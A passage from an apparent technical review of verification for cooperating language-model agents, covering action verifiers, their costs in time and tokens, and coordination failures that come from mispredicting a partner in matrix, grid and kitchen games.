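Belief Correction deals with that case after the teammate has moved. Labelling a prediction as wrong, instead of overwriting it with what happened, gives the model a chance to work out why it was mistaken. In one kitchen, ProAgent scored 204 with its predictions and 184 without them. That test compares predicting with not predicting, so it does not show how much the corrections help.

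*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment that tested verification with many more games. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and sort objects into bins. Each can reach only part of the table and has only some of the rules about where the objects belong. On each turn, an agent can move an object, share a rule or ask for one.

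The verifier is an ordinary program with three parts. An affordance check tests whether the agent can physically make the move. A communication check looks for faults such as telling the partner something it has already heard. A reasoning check tests whether the move fits the rules the agent has and anything that follows from them. For example, if objects A and B belong in the same row, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. The agent proposes four actions and takes the first one that passes.

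Verification raised the success rate by about 10 to 40 percentage points in every configuration, each tested on 300 games. A pair of GPT-4o agents improved from 51% to 80%. Among agents that could both ask and share, the best were based on a small Llama 3.1 model trained for the game, and they improved from 58.7% to 89.3%. On puzzles larger than those in their training, their success rate rose from 31% to 76%.

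The improvement varied by type of mistake. For the Llama 3.1 agents, the table gives the share of all steps with each error.

| Error | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplying the placement rules | 28.2% | 14.1% |
| Reaching for an object that is not there | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Choosing a bin out of reach | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Sharing redundant information | 14.0% | 9.6% |
| Guessing a bin wrongly | 8.6% | 6.1% |

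Some errors remained even though a program can recognise them. One likely reason is that the agent's four proposals were often similar, so all of them could be wrong.

Wrong guesses are harder to catch, because the agent lacks the information to rule them out. In games where the agents could not communicate at all, verification reduced wrong guesses only from 16.1% to 14.8% of steps. The verifier had no access to the partner's rules either, so it could not tell a right guess from a wrong one.

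### Which verifiers could detect a false partner prediction

A verifier can reject a false prediction only if it has evidence about the partner. Althoubi's command checks have none, and neither does a validator that tests one agent's plan. The Hanabi verifier receives a description of the partner's cards and knowledge, but its prompt does not cover how the partner will respond to a hint.

The communication check in the sorting game can detect one kind of mistaken belief about a partner. If an agent is about to share a rule it thinks is new to its partner, the message history can show that the partner already has it, but not what the partner will do next.

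Checking each action could not make up for the mismatch between partners in Peng and colleagues' mixed pairs. They paired an agent that could share rules but not ask for them with one that could ask but could share only when asked. The first agent therefore had no way to request the rules it needed from the second. This pair succeeded in only 41% of games with the verifier running, compared with 89.3% for two agents that could both ask and share freely.

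BlackSwan could catch a false prediction that rests on a fact the agent can look up. For example, the dinner guest's cancellation message already exists when the agent draws up the bill. Predictions about another agent's future choice are harder to check. An Overcooked agent might suspect that its partner is about to step into the same square, but no read-only action could confirm or rule this out, so BlackSwan would mark the suspicion as deferred and let the agent step forward.

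A strong model judge could do somewhat better by comparing the prediction with the partner's earlier moves. Its verdict would also be a prediction, though, and a judge based on the same model might make the same mistake. Comparing several finished attempts, as *LLM-as-a-Verifier* does, would show which ones went badly, but an agent working with a live partner usually gets only one attempt.

ProAgent's Belief Correction is the only method tested here that directly compares a prediction with what the partner did, but it does so too late to stop the move that relied on that prediction.

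## What verification costs in time, tokens and complexity

Mu and colleagues left out a verifier because they considered current models reliable enough. They added that omitting it also made the agent faster and the system simpler. The delay a verifier adds depends mainly on whether it is an ordinary program or a language model. A program usually finishes in milliseconds, but somebody has to write and maintain its rules. A language model needs less preparation, but it can take seconds and has to process the relevant history again on every call.

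### How long a check takes

A sound validator is fast because it doesn't have to search for a plan. *PDDL2.1* (2011) explains that a plan is a finite list of actions, so a program can validate it by simulating the actions in order. A planner may have to explore a vast number of alternatives to find the same plan. Corrêa and colleagues allowed the planner LAMA up to 30 minutes per task. The method in *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) depends on validation being faster than planning, because it validates one candidate plan after another.

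Plans with timed actions are harder to check. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a validator for such plans that is mathematically proven correct. The validator was consistently slower than VAL on tasks from a planning competition, but it never took more than a second.

| Check | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Program compares a mathematical answer with the correct one | 0.059 milliseconds | Khosravi and Huo |
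| Program inspects a shell command | 2.55 milliseconds (median) | Althoubi |
| Proven validator checks a plan with timed actions | Never more than 1 second | *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* |
| Language model judges a mathematical answer | 3.16 seconds | Khosravi and Huo |

These timings come from different computers and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The model judge took about 1,200 times as long as the shell-command check.

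The shell-command check is much slower the first time it runs on a new tool, because it has to read the tool's help text. This one-time step took 2.85 seconds or less in 95% of cases. A builder can avoid the delay by running the step for every installed tool before the agent starts work.

### Delay with a moving partner

Verification delay matters in a shared kitchen because the partner can make a good action useless before the check ends. A ten-second check doesn't harm a Blocksworld plan, since the blocks stay in place until the robot hand moves them.

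Suppose the partner spoils the agent's chosen action at random moments, on average once every 10 seconds. The action then has a probability of e<sup>−t/10</sup> of still working after a delay of t seconds. Waiting 3.16 seconds for a judge therefore spoils about 27% of the actions that would otherwise have worked. Even if the judge caught every error and supplied the right action with no further delay, it would be worth running only if more than 27% of the agent's actions were wrong. For a check that takes 2.55 milliseconds, the threshold is about 0.03%.

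The calculation assumes that a late action does as much harm as a wrong one. If a wrong action could start a fire and a late one only wastes a step, the judge is worth running even when errors are much rarer. The harm from delay also depends on the game. In Hanabi, the partner can't move until the agent finishes its turn, so a slow judge may annoy a human player but doesn't make the chosen card worse.

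Agashe and colleagues already considered their language-model agents too slow for real-time use, and adding a judge would make them slower. A builder could run the judge early, while the agent is still crossing the kitchen, and repeat only a fast legality check just before the agent acts, which would at least catch an occupied square.

### Counting the calls of an adaptive agent

The adaptive agent of Mu and colleagues already makes several model calls at every step, so one more changes less than it would for a simple agent. The agent has to work out six answers:

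1. What an order-0 partner would do.
2. What the agent itself would do at order 0, which an order-1 partner would try to predict.
3. What an order-1 partner would do, given answer 2.
4. What the agent would do at order 1, given answer 1. An order-2 partner would try to predict this.
5. What an order-2 partner would do, given answer 4.
6. What the agent should actually do, given whichever of answers 1, 3 and 5 comes from the order that has predicted this partner best.

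If each answer takes one call, the total is six, or seven if the software recomputes answer 1 while simulating the order-2 partner. These totals are estimates from the published algorithm, because the instructions in the paper's code repository, *Adaptive-ToM* by ChunjiangMonkey, don't give a call count. The repository lists the same agents of orders 0, 1 and 2 and the adaptive agent. Its program for the grid games logs prompts and responses, so someone who runs it could check the number.

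| Agent | Calls per step | With a judge on the final action | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Order 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Order 2 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Adaptive, reusing answer 1 | 6 | 7 | 17% |
| Adaptive, without reuse | 7 | 8 | 14% |

Adding a judge can increase the delay by a larger percentage than it increases the number of calls. Answers 2 and 3 don't depend on answers 1, 4 and 5, so the software could work out the two groups in parallel. The longest chain is then four calls (answers 1, 4, 5 and 6), and a judge makes it five. If all calls take equally long, the agent makes 17% more calls but takes 25% longer to move. Each rejection adds at least two calls, one for a new action and one to judge it.

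The latency added by verification is therefore a stronger objection for an order-0 agent than for the adaptive agent, which already makes several extra model calls to predict its partner. Checking the final action with an ordinary program would add no model calls to either agent.

### A model judge on every action

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured the cost of having a model judge check a customer-service agent throughout its work. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The tests covered 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Sah and colleagues compared three designs:

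- The baseline agent makes one model call per turn, and the system carries out its action immediately.
- Triad uses the same model in three roles. It plans the next step, proposes an action, and judges that action before the system carries it out.
- Triad-Safety works like Triad, but the judge's instructions also contain the company's rules.

The experiment had 2,970 episodes, with three runs of each task for every model and design. When the judge rejects an action, the model receives the objection and tries again, up to three times per turn. After three rejections, the system accepts the last proposal so that the conversation can continue.

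The table compares the baseline with Triad-Safety. Calls and tokens are averages per episode.

| Model and service | Calls | Tokens (thousands) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 11.6 → 25.0 (2.2×) | 32.5 → 90.1 (2.8×) | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 13.1 → 26.3 (2.0×) | 32.1 → 83.3 (2.6×) | 21.2% → 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 18.0 → 29.7 (1.7×) | 58.3 → 128.7 (2.2×) | 28.7% → 25.3% |
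| GLM-4-9B, retail | 18.4 → 29.7 (1.6×) | 52.9 → 107.7 (2.0×) | 4.9% → 5.5% |

Token use increased more than the number of calls because each call processes the conversation again, and the plans and verdicts make that conversation longer. With GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, Triad used 130,000 tokens per episode on average, but one episode in 20 used about 355,000 or more.

Part of the increase comes from the planner that Triad adds along with the judge. Sah and colleagues did not test a judge without a planner, so their figures are an upper limit on the judge's share of the increase. The whole increase is still smaller than in Göbel and colleagues' Blocksworld test, where step-by-step self-assessment used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved problem.

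The extra calls helped little. The judge intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke a rule, yet no design completed more than 5.3% of tasks without breaking one. One reason is that a single missed violation is enough to fail an episode. If an agent attempts ten violations and the judge has a 94% chance of catching each, it catches all ten only about 54% of the time. Another reason is that the judge was instructed to approve lookups, some of which a later audit counted as violations.

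Sah and colleagues report that agents recovered from a block between almost 0% and 21% of the time, depending on the task. They conclude that the models could not find a permitted alternative. However, the 0% recovery rate for GPT-OSS-20B after safety rejections in retail is based on only three cases. The agents also failed most of the time when nothing blocked them. Across the two designs with a judge, 21.3% of episodes succeeded when there was no rejection or error from the database tools, compared with 18.7% when there was only a rejection and 7.7% when there were both.

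The rule of accepting an action after three refusals barely affected these results. It applied in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a judge, and only one of those 28 succeeded. The judge had given the same reason for all three refusals, so more attempts would probably not have helped. More capable models may recover better from refusals. In Oh and colleagues' AppWorld tests, BlackSwan blocked over half of the actions it checked and still raised the success rate considerably.

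Verification can also save resources by ending a hopeless run. In a small pilot with an 8-billion-parameter model, *VReAct* tested agents on ten questions that each required four linked searches. The two designs without verification answered none of the questions, and every run continued until it reached a step or token limit. A verified design answered eight and declined the other two. Simple programs made eight of the nine corrections, and a model judge made the other. The verified agents also had new controls that prevented repeated actions, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

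### Checking only some steps

A coding agent may take dozens of steps to fix one fault, so checking every step takes a lot of compute. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the steps where a check helps most. They ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. At each step they chose to verify, the model proposed several possible actions and then judged which one to carry out. Verification therefore uses tokens to write the alternatives as well as to judge them.

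The table gives results for five proposed actions per verified step. Costs are relative to the agent without a verifier.

| Steps verified | Share of steps | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68× |
| While writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
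| While finishing up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |

Verifying only the closing phase had the best result and the lowest cost of any verified version. Verifying every fifth step cost more and solved eight fewer problems. This suggests that it matters which steps a builder verifies, but the evidence is weak. Each verified version ran once, and their results ranged from 75.0% to 76.6%, which is about as wide as the baseline's spread of ±1.4 points over three runs. The costs also leave out the separate language model that identified the agent's phase.

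Fewer steps can offset part of the cost. Zou and colleagues give a formula for this, and an example shows how far short the savings fall. Suppose that reading the history costs an agent 4 units over a whole run and writing its actions costs 1 unit, for a total of 5. Verification with three candidates at every step changes this as follows:

- Reading costs 4 units for the first candidates and 0.8 for each of the other two sets, because providers charge less for text a model has just processed. The total is 5.6.
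- Writing three sets of candidates costs 3 units.
- The judge spends 4 units on reading and 2 on writing its verdicts.

The total is 14.6 units, so the run would have to be 66% shorter to break even. The largest reductions Zou and colleagues observed were 17% and 19%. If the agent verifies only 5% of its steps, the total is about 5.5 units, and the run would have to be 9% shorter to break even.

Zou and colleagues then trained a small verifier from Qwen3.5-4B to score each action the agent proposes. If the score is high enough, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it proposes alternatives and the verifier picks the best. This raised the share of problems solved from 75.5% to 77.2%, averaged over repeated runs, at 1.09 times the baseline cost. The agent had to propose alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model whose actions were not in the verifier's training data,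 the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost.

These costs exclude the small verifier because it runs on the builder's own hardware. But it has to score every proposed action, including the 96.6% it lets through, and the agent must wait for each score. Zou and colleagues do not report how long that takes. They also needed a much larger model, GPT-5.6, to label the training examples. A builder could skip the training and use the original Qwen3.5-4B, which reached 76.9% in the same role, but that version cost 1.20 times the baseline.

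### Rules, false alarms and loops

Verifying with ordinary programs avoids most of this extra time and token use. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four short programs, called gates, for the airline tasks in a newer version of τ-bench. Before an agent changes a booking, the gates look up the relevant records and block the change if it would break a rule. They use no model calls. With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues tested it only once.

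The gates still took work to get right. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked change with the correct solution to the task. One gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, while another was right in only 2 of 42 and mostly stopped the agent from doing its job. When Reddy and colleagues removed gates one at a time from a set of five, the success rate fell only when they removed the gate that was always right. A builder who measured only the overall improvement might have kept all five.

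Rules that work with one model may need another audit when the model changes. Reddy and colleagues chose the gates using GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, three tasks in which the gates intervened had worse results than they did without the gates.

*Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* notes that emergency teams can reuse much of a formal task description from one mission to the next, but some details will change. A reused description may give the wrong number of responders or omit a constraint that people take for granted. A validator that relies on it would then approve plans that can't work or reject ones that can. Numerical settings can also cause errors. VAL allows a small tolerance when it checks times, and it can reject a valid plan if that tolerance is too high.

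A correct rejection can also leave an agent stuck. In one airline task, a gate repeatedly blocked GPT-4o-mini, which failed all five attempts because it never found a permitted way to finish. The builder must therefore decide what happens when the agent runs out of attempts. Sah and colleagues' system accepts the last proposal, while *VReAct* stops and reports which check the proposal failed.

Designers must also decide what happens when the verifier itself crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the agent's action go ahead if a gate fails with an error. This keeps a faulty gate from stopping all work, but the agent then runs unchecked, and the user may not notice. Stopping would be safer for irreversible actions.

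Adding a verifier can change how an agent works. When Zou and colleagues told MiniMax-M2.7 that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked for varied alternatives, it solved about 70% of the problems, compared with 75.5% without a verifier. The agent took fewer steps and departed most from its usual routine early on, when it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it. The same kind of verification didn't lower the solve rate when the agent didn't know about it.

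Some checks are not worth this trouble because another part of the system already does the same job. Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on retail tasks, where the database tools already block most forbidden changes. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, which could be chance, and a bug in the gates rejected some corrected actions that the tools would have accepted. Mu and colleagues' Overcooked agent already chooses from a list of available actions, so a second legality check would add little except another part to maintain.

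## How a wrong prediction of a partner becomes a joint failure

Two agents can choose a permitted action at every step, carry it out correctly and still achieve nothing together. A very simple example is Mu and colleagues' 15-round matrix game, in which both players earn 5 points whenever one chooses A and the other B. Every run starts with both players choosing the same action, because players who differ once tend to keep differing, and with random openings about half the pairs would succeed by luck.

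### Playing out the rounds

Suppose both players have just chosen A and remember only the last round. An order-0 agent acts as though the partner will choose A again, so it switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to make that switch, so it stays with A.

| Round | Two order-0 agents | Two order-1 agents | Order 0 with order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, A | A, A | A, A |
| 1 | B, B: 0 points | A, A: 0 points | B, A: 5 points |
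| 2 | A, A: 0 points | A, A: 0 points | B, A: 5 points |
| 3 | B, B: 0 points | A, A: 0 points | B, A: 5 points |
| After 15 | 0 points | 0 points | 75 points |

Two order-0 agents keep switching at the same time, and two order-1 agents keep waiting for each other. When an order-0 agent is paired with an order-1 agent, the order-1 agent predicts its partner correctly every time. An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay put, so in this game it makes the same choices as an order-0 agent. It therefore scores 75 with an order-1 partner and 0 with a partner of order 0 or 2.

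A legality check would pass all 30 choices in every column, since A and B are always allowed. The experiment produced these scores in all 30 runs of each pairing.

The zeros are also evidence that the model reliably made the choices its theory-of-mind order implied. If one agent had strayed from its usual choice even once, the two agents would have chosen differently, and their rules would then have kept their choices different. That never happened in the 450 rounds that each failing pair played, so the model's consistency kept the pair at zero.

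Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a general version of this result. Two copies of a program with no randomness, given the same input, always get the lowest possible payoff in a game that rewards them for differing. In the matrix game, choosing by coin toss each round would earn 37.5 points on average. Tossing the coin only after the two choices match, and otherwise repeating the last choice, would earn about 70.

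Ballestero and colleagues also asked 16 language models to name something, such as a city, that another player would not name. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 9% for two different models and 4% for two people.

### Occasional and systematic errors

An agent with the right model of its partner can still make an occasional mistake. Suppose an order-1 agent mispredicts its order-0 partner at random with probability e. Each mistake makes their choices match, so the pair fails that round, and then their usual choices separate them again. The expected score is therefore 75(1 − e), which is 7.5 points lower when e = 0.1 than when the agent makes no mistakes.

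An agent with the wrong model of its partner loses all 75, because it makes the same mistake in every round. Asking the language model again helps only with random errors. If an agent makes three independent predictions and takes the majority, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, but if all three rest on the same false assumption about the partner, the majority is wrong too.

Random errors can help a badly matched pair. If two order-1 agents each strayed from their usual choice in 10% of rounds, their expected score would rise from 0 to about 33, because a stray choice by one agent breaks the tie.

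An average error rate does not show whether errors are random or concentrated in a few partners. Suppose a builder tests an agent with 100 partners and finds that 10% of its predictions are wrong. If the errors are random, each pair scores about 67.5 points on average. If they all come from 10 partners that the agent misunderstands, 90 pairs score 75 and 10 score nothing. The builder needs the error rate for each partner to tell these cases apart.

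### Corridors and kitchens

Mu and colleagues found the same pattern in their other tasks. In a second version of the matrix game, each agent sees how often its partner has chosen each option, instead of the partner's last choice. The second grid is narrower than the first, so one agent must move away from its goal to let the other pass. The table gives average points for the matrix games and average steps for the other tasks. Failed runs count as 30 steps in the grids and 100 in Overcooked. A range covers the two ways of assigning the agents to the player positions.

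| Orders | Matrix, last choice | Matrix, counts | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 16.0–22.0 | 28.2–30.0 | 29.9–30.0 | 95.0–99.1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 75 | 6.0 | 7.1–8.1 | 43.8–44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 75 | 5.9–6.1 | 7.1–7.9 | 48.9–51.0 |

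Pairs whose orders differed by one needed about 6 steps in the first grid and 44 to 51 in Overcooked. The other pairs often reached the step limit. Two order-0 cooks never delivered a soup in 100 steps.

Badly matched pairs earned their few points with counts because the model's choices became partly random. Agents that switch together choose A and B about equally often, so the counts soon stop favouring either option. Two order-1 agents never switch, so their counts become more lopsided and they still score nothing.

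These tasks are unusually hard for badly matched pairs. Mu and colleagues rearranged the Overcooked kitchen to make it fully symmetrical, which removed differences the cooks could have used to divide the work. In an ordinary kitchen, one cook is often closer to the pot, and a wrong prediction may waste only a few steps.

Wrong predictions do less harm in their three-action game. Players choose A, B or C and again score when they differ, so any choice by the partner now leaves two options that score. With memory of the last choice, badly matched pairs averaged between 40.5 and 66 points, and well-matched pairs between 46.5 and 74. The gap between the two groups' averages shrank from 75 points to about 7. One of the well-matched pairings averaged less than the 50 points that choosing at random would earn.

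Mu and colleagues also raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 for this game, which made its choices more random. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the extra option from that of the added randomness. Both should help a pair that is stuck, but randomness should hurt a pair that is already coordinating.

### The same failure in newer models

LLaMA-3.3-70B, the model in those experiments, is two years old, and some newer models are much better at choosing differently from a copy of themselves. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games without communication. It scored joint results from −1 for the worst to 1 for the best, with 0 for a standard equilibrium of the game. In games that reward different choices, several small open models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two players with identical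 prompts could not reliably do that well, so the copies probably used some difference between their positions as Player 1 and Player 2.

Stronger models can still misjudge a partner from another company. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also switch a light on or off without losing points, but the players have not agreed what the light means.

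In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognised that any meaning given to the light would be arbitrary but still used "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant the dog. Both moves were legal, and each would have worked with a partner that shared the same convention. But Alice had no grounds to be more than 75% sure that Bob would read the light correctly. If Bob always guesses, she needed to be that sure for the light to be better than removing the wall, because 10q − 10(1 − q) exceeds 5 only when q, the probability she gives to a correct reading, is above 0.75.

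Telling a model about its partner did not solve the problem. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases with the ordinary prompt, but in only about 5% when told that Bob was an identical copy. It then switched on the light no matter which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information.

Hayler and colleagues found that performance did not improve steadily with capability. Qwen3-14B chose the safe option more reliably than the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 to remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Developers therefore can't assume that a model upgrade will fix this kind of error.

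### Learning from the partner's last move

The adaptive agent of Mu and colleagues checks its assumptions after each move, on much the same principle as ProAgent's Belief Correction. Each of the three possible orders is a hypothesis about the partner's next move, and the agent records an error against every one that turns out wrong. It then uses one of two methods to choose a hypothesis for the next round:

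- Follow-the-Leader uses the hypothesis with the fewest errors so far.
- Hedge gives each hypothesis a weight, multiplies the weight by e<sup>−1</sup> (about 0.37) after each error, and picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to the weights.

Follow-the-Leader works well with a partner that does not adapt. It scored 75 with partners of order 0 or 2, and 70 with an order-1 partner. The order-1 score is 5 points lower because an agent that begins by assuming order 0 waits for a switch that never comes and loses the first round. It then corrects itself for the other 14 rounds.

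Two Follow-the-Leader agents score 0 together because they make the same correction at the same time. The table is based on the assumption that they break ties in favour of the lowest order, which fits the scores above.

| Round | Hypothesis in use | Expected of partner | Both choose | Errors for orders 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 0 (tie) | Switch to B | A | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | Order 1 | Stay with A | B | 1, 1, 1 |
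| 3 | Order 0 (tie) | Switch to A | B | 2, 1, 2 |
| 4 | Order 1 | Stay with B | A | 2, 2, 2 |

The pattern then repeats. Each hypothesis is right about half the time, but the agents always use one that is about to fail. A different tie-breaking rule would not help if both agents followed it, since they would still have the same records and make the same choice.

Hedge avoids this because each agent makes its own random draw. In the first round the weights are equal, and two of the three hypotheses imply that the partner will switch. Each agent therefore stays with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3, so the two differ with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. Once they differ, all three hypotheses imply that the partner will repeat its choice, and the pair stays coordinated. Continuing the calculation through the later rounds gives an average of about 1.3 lost rounds and a score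 of about 69. In the experiment, two Hedge agents scored 68 when they saw the last choice and 64 when they saw counts.

The randomness slightly lowers scores with simpler partners. With an order-0 partner, Hedge scored about 73 and Follow-the-Leader scored 75. In the grid games, two Hedge agents needed about 8 and 9 steps, compared with 21 and 27 for two Follow-the-Leader agents. In Overcooked, both kinds of pair took about 51 steps, perhaps because the model's less consistent choices in that game were enough to separate the cooks.

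Even a good late check can't correct a wrong prediction until the partner makes a move that shows how it behaves. In one Overcooked example, the adaptive agent learned nothing about its partner in the first four steps, because nothing the cooks did required coordination. At step 5 both headed for the pot and could collide for the first time. An order-0 partner walked into the same square as the agent and blocked them both, while an order-1 partner waited. By step 6 the agent had adjusted, yielding to the order-0 partner and going ahead of the order-1 partner. A collision is acceptable in a kitchen, but two cars on a narrow road could crash before either had any evidence about the other.

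### A verifier for predictions

The agents' actions were already legal, so a useful verifier here would test their predictions. A simple test would help two order-1 agents coordinate in the matrix game. If an agent's predictions are normally right 90% of the time, three in a row should all be wrong only once in 1,000 tries. After three wrong predictions in a row, the agent could stop trusting its model of the partner, toss a coin whenever the two agents' choices match, and otherwise repeat its last choice. The pair would lose the first three rounds and about one more on average, scoring about 55 instead of 0. This works even if only one of them runs the test.

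Such a test can reject every hypothesis as well as rank them. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) points out that comparing models of a partner shows only which is most likely relative to the others, and that all of them may be wrong. Two Follow-the-Leader agents are in this position. After ten rounds, each of the three hypotheses has been right five times. A model that is right 90% of the time would have about a 0.2% chance of doing that badly, so a test would reject all three.

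A model of the partner that gives only probabilities is harder to test, because no single move can contradict it. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) addresses this with a statistical test that compares a series of moves with the model's predictions. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht, 2019) presents an algorithm that runs such a test during the interaction and needs little computation.

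In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to language-model agents in a cooking game. Their agent estimates which job its partner is doing, such as washing dishes. If the estimate has been stable and confident but the partner's moves become unlikely under it, the agent interrupts its own job and replans. This check comes late, but it can still save many steps when much of the job remains.

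In an open kitchen with partners that preferred plating or washing, the agent averaged 1,533 points when it could interrupt itself and 1,190 when it could not. It interrupted itself only twice per episode. A version in which a model judge decided when to replan earned 1,480 points with 119 replans. Scores varied widely between runs, and the version with the judge scored higher with partners that preferred chopping or filling pots, at 403 points to 337. The test also made little difference in a kitchen where the cooks depended closely on each other, and Goel and colleagues had to write the list of possible jobs by hand.

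An agent can also question its assumption before it moves. When Hayler and colleagues added an instruction to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, the agents in the animal game consistently removed the wall and took the safe 5 points. The matrix game has no safe option. Choosing A while the partner chooses B is exactly as arbitrary as the reverse, so an agent that rejected arbitrary conventions would have to reject both actions.

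Builders can sometimes remove the need for a prediction by giving the agents different roles. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model collect eight objects, and only one agent could take a given object at a time. The instructions told each agent to use the scene and its own role to work out how to divide the objects. At temperature 0, the pair finished 0.7% of the tasks when both agents had the same description, 92.7% when they were called "A0" and "A1", and 100% when they were called leader and follower. The labels alone did not help. In one version of the task, agents with the leader and follower labels but ordinary prompts never finished at temperature 0.

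## How accurately agents predict partners, and whether predicting helps

Agents without assigned roles have to work out what their partner is going to do. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) tested whether writing down a prediction before acting helps an agent. Writing one down made the pair less successful in nearly every comparison. Other experiments have found benefits from modelling a partner, but mostly from recognising what the partner is already doing.

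### Two agents in one house

Each task placed a robot and a simulated human in a house with several rooms and gave them a job, such as moving plates from the dining table to the kitchen. Copies of the same language model controlled both. The agents knew the house's layout but had to find the objects, and they could not talk to each other. Both could carry things, but only the simulated human could clean, fill, pour, or switch appliances on and off. A task ended when both agents had declared they were done.

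Szlatincsán and colleagues switched three features on and off:

- **Partner's state:** while the agents are in the same room, each receives a description of what the other is visibly doing, such as walking or picking up an apple.
- **Object knowledge:** while they are in the same room, software merges what the two agents know about where objects are.
- **Prediction:** each time an agent plans, it names its partner's next action before choosing its own.

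They ran all eight combinations with four models on the same 1,000 tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without and then with prediction.

| Information shared | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
| Object knowledge | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
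| Partner's state | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Prediction lowered success in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The one increase, of 1.9 points, is small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek, the most successful planner, lost the most when the agents shared no information, and its tasks also took 42% more simulated time.

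Seeing the partner's state was more useful. It reduced unnecessary object moves for every model, for example from 38.2% to 28.1% of DeepSeek's actions. Sharing object knowledge made tasks about a quarter shorter for Gemini and DeepSeek, with little change in success. The smallest model did worse with object knowledge alone. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that it failed to identify which of the newly listed objects its partner was already handling.

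### How often the predictions were right

The agents plan at different moments, so one usually makes its prediction while the other is in the middle of an action. Szlatincsán and colleagues therefore used both lenient scoring, which accepts the partner's current or next action, and strict scoring, which accepts only the next one. If the partner is carrying a cup to a table, "go to the table" is correct under lenient scoring, but the correct prediction under strict scoring is that the partner will put the cup down.

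The table shows how accurately the robot predicts the simulated human's actions. The first four columns of figures cover only the type of action, such as "pick up" or "clean". For the last column, the prediction must also have the right objects and places.

| Model | Nothing shared, lenient | Nothing shared, strict | Both shared, lenient | Both shared, strict | Both shared, strict, all details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
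| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.8% | 23.1% | 37.9% | 26.2% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 27.5% | 55.5% | 35.4% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 38.0% | 23.1% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.9% | 18.7% | 49.0% | 31.5% | 19.8% |

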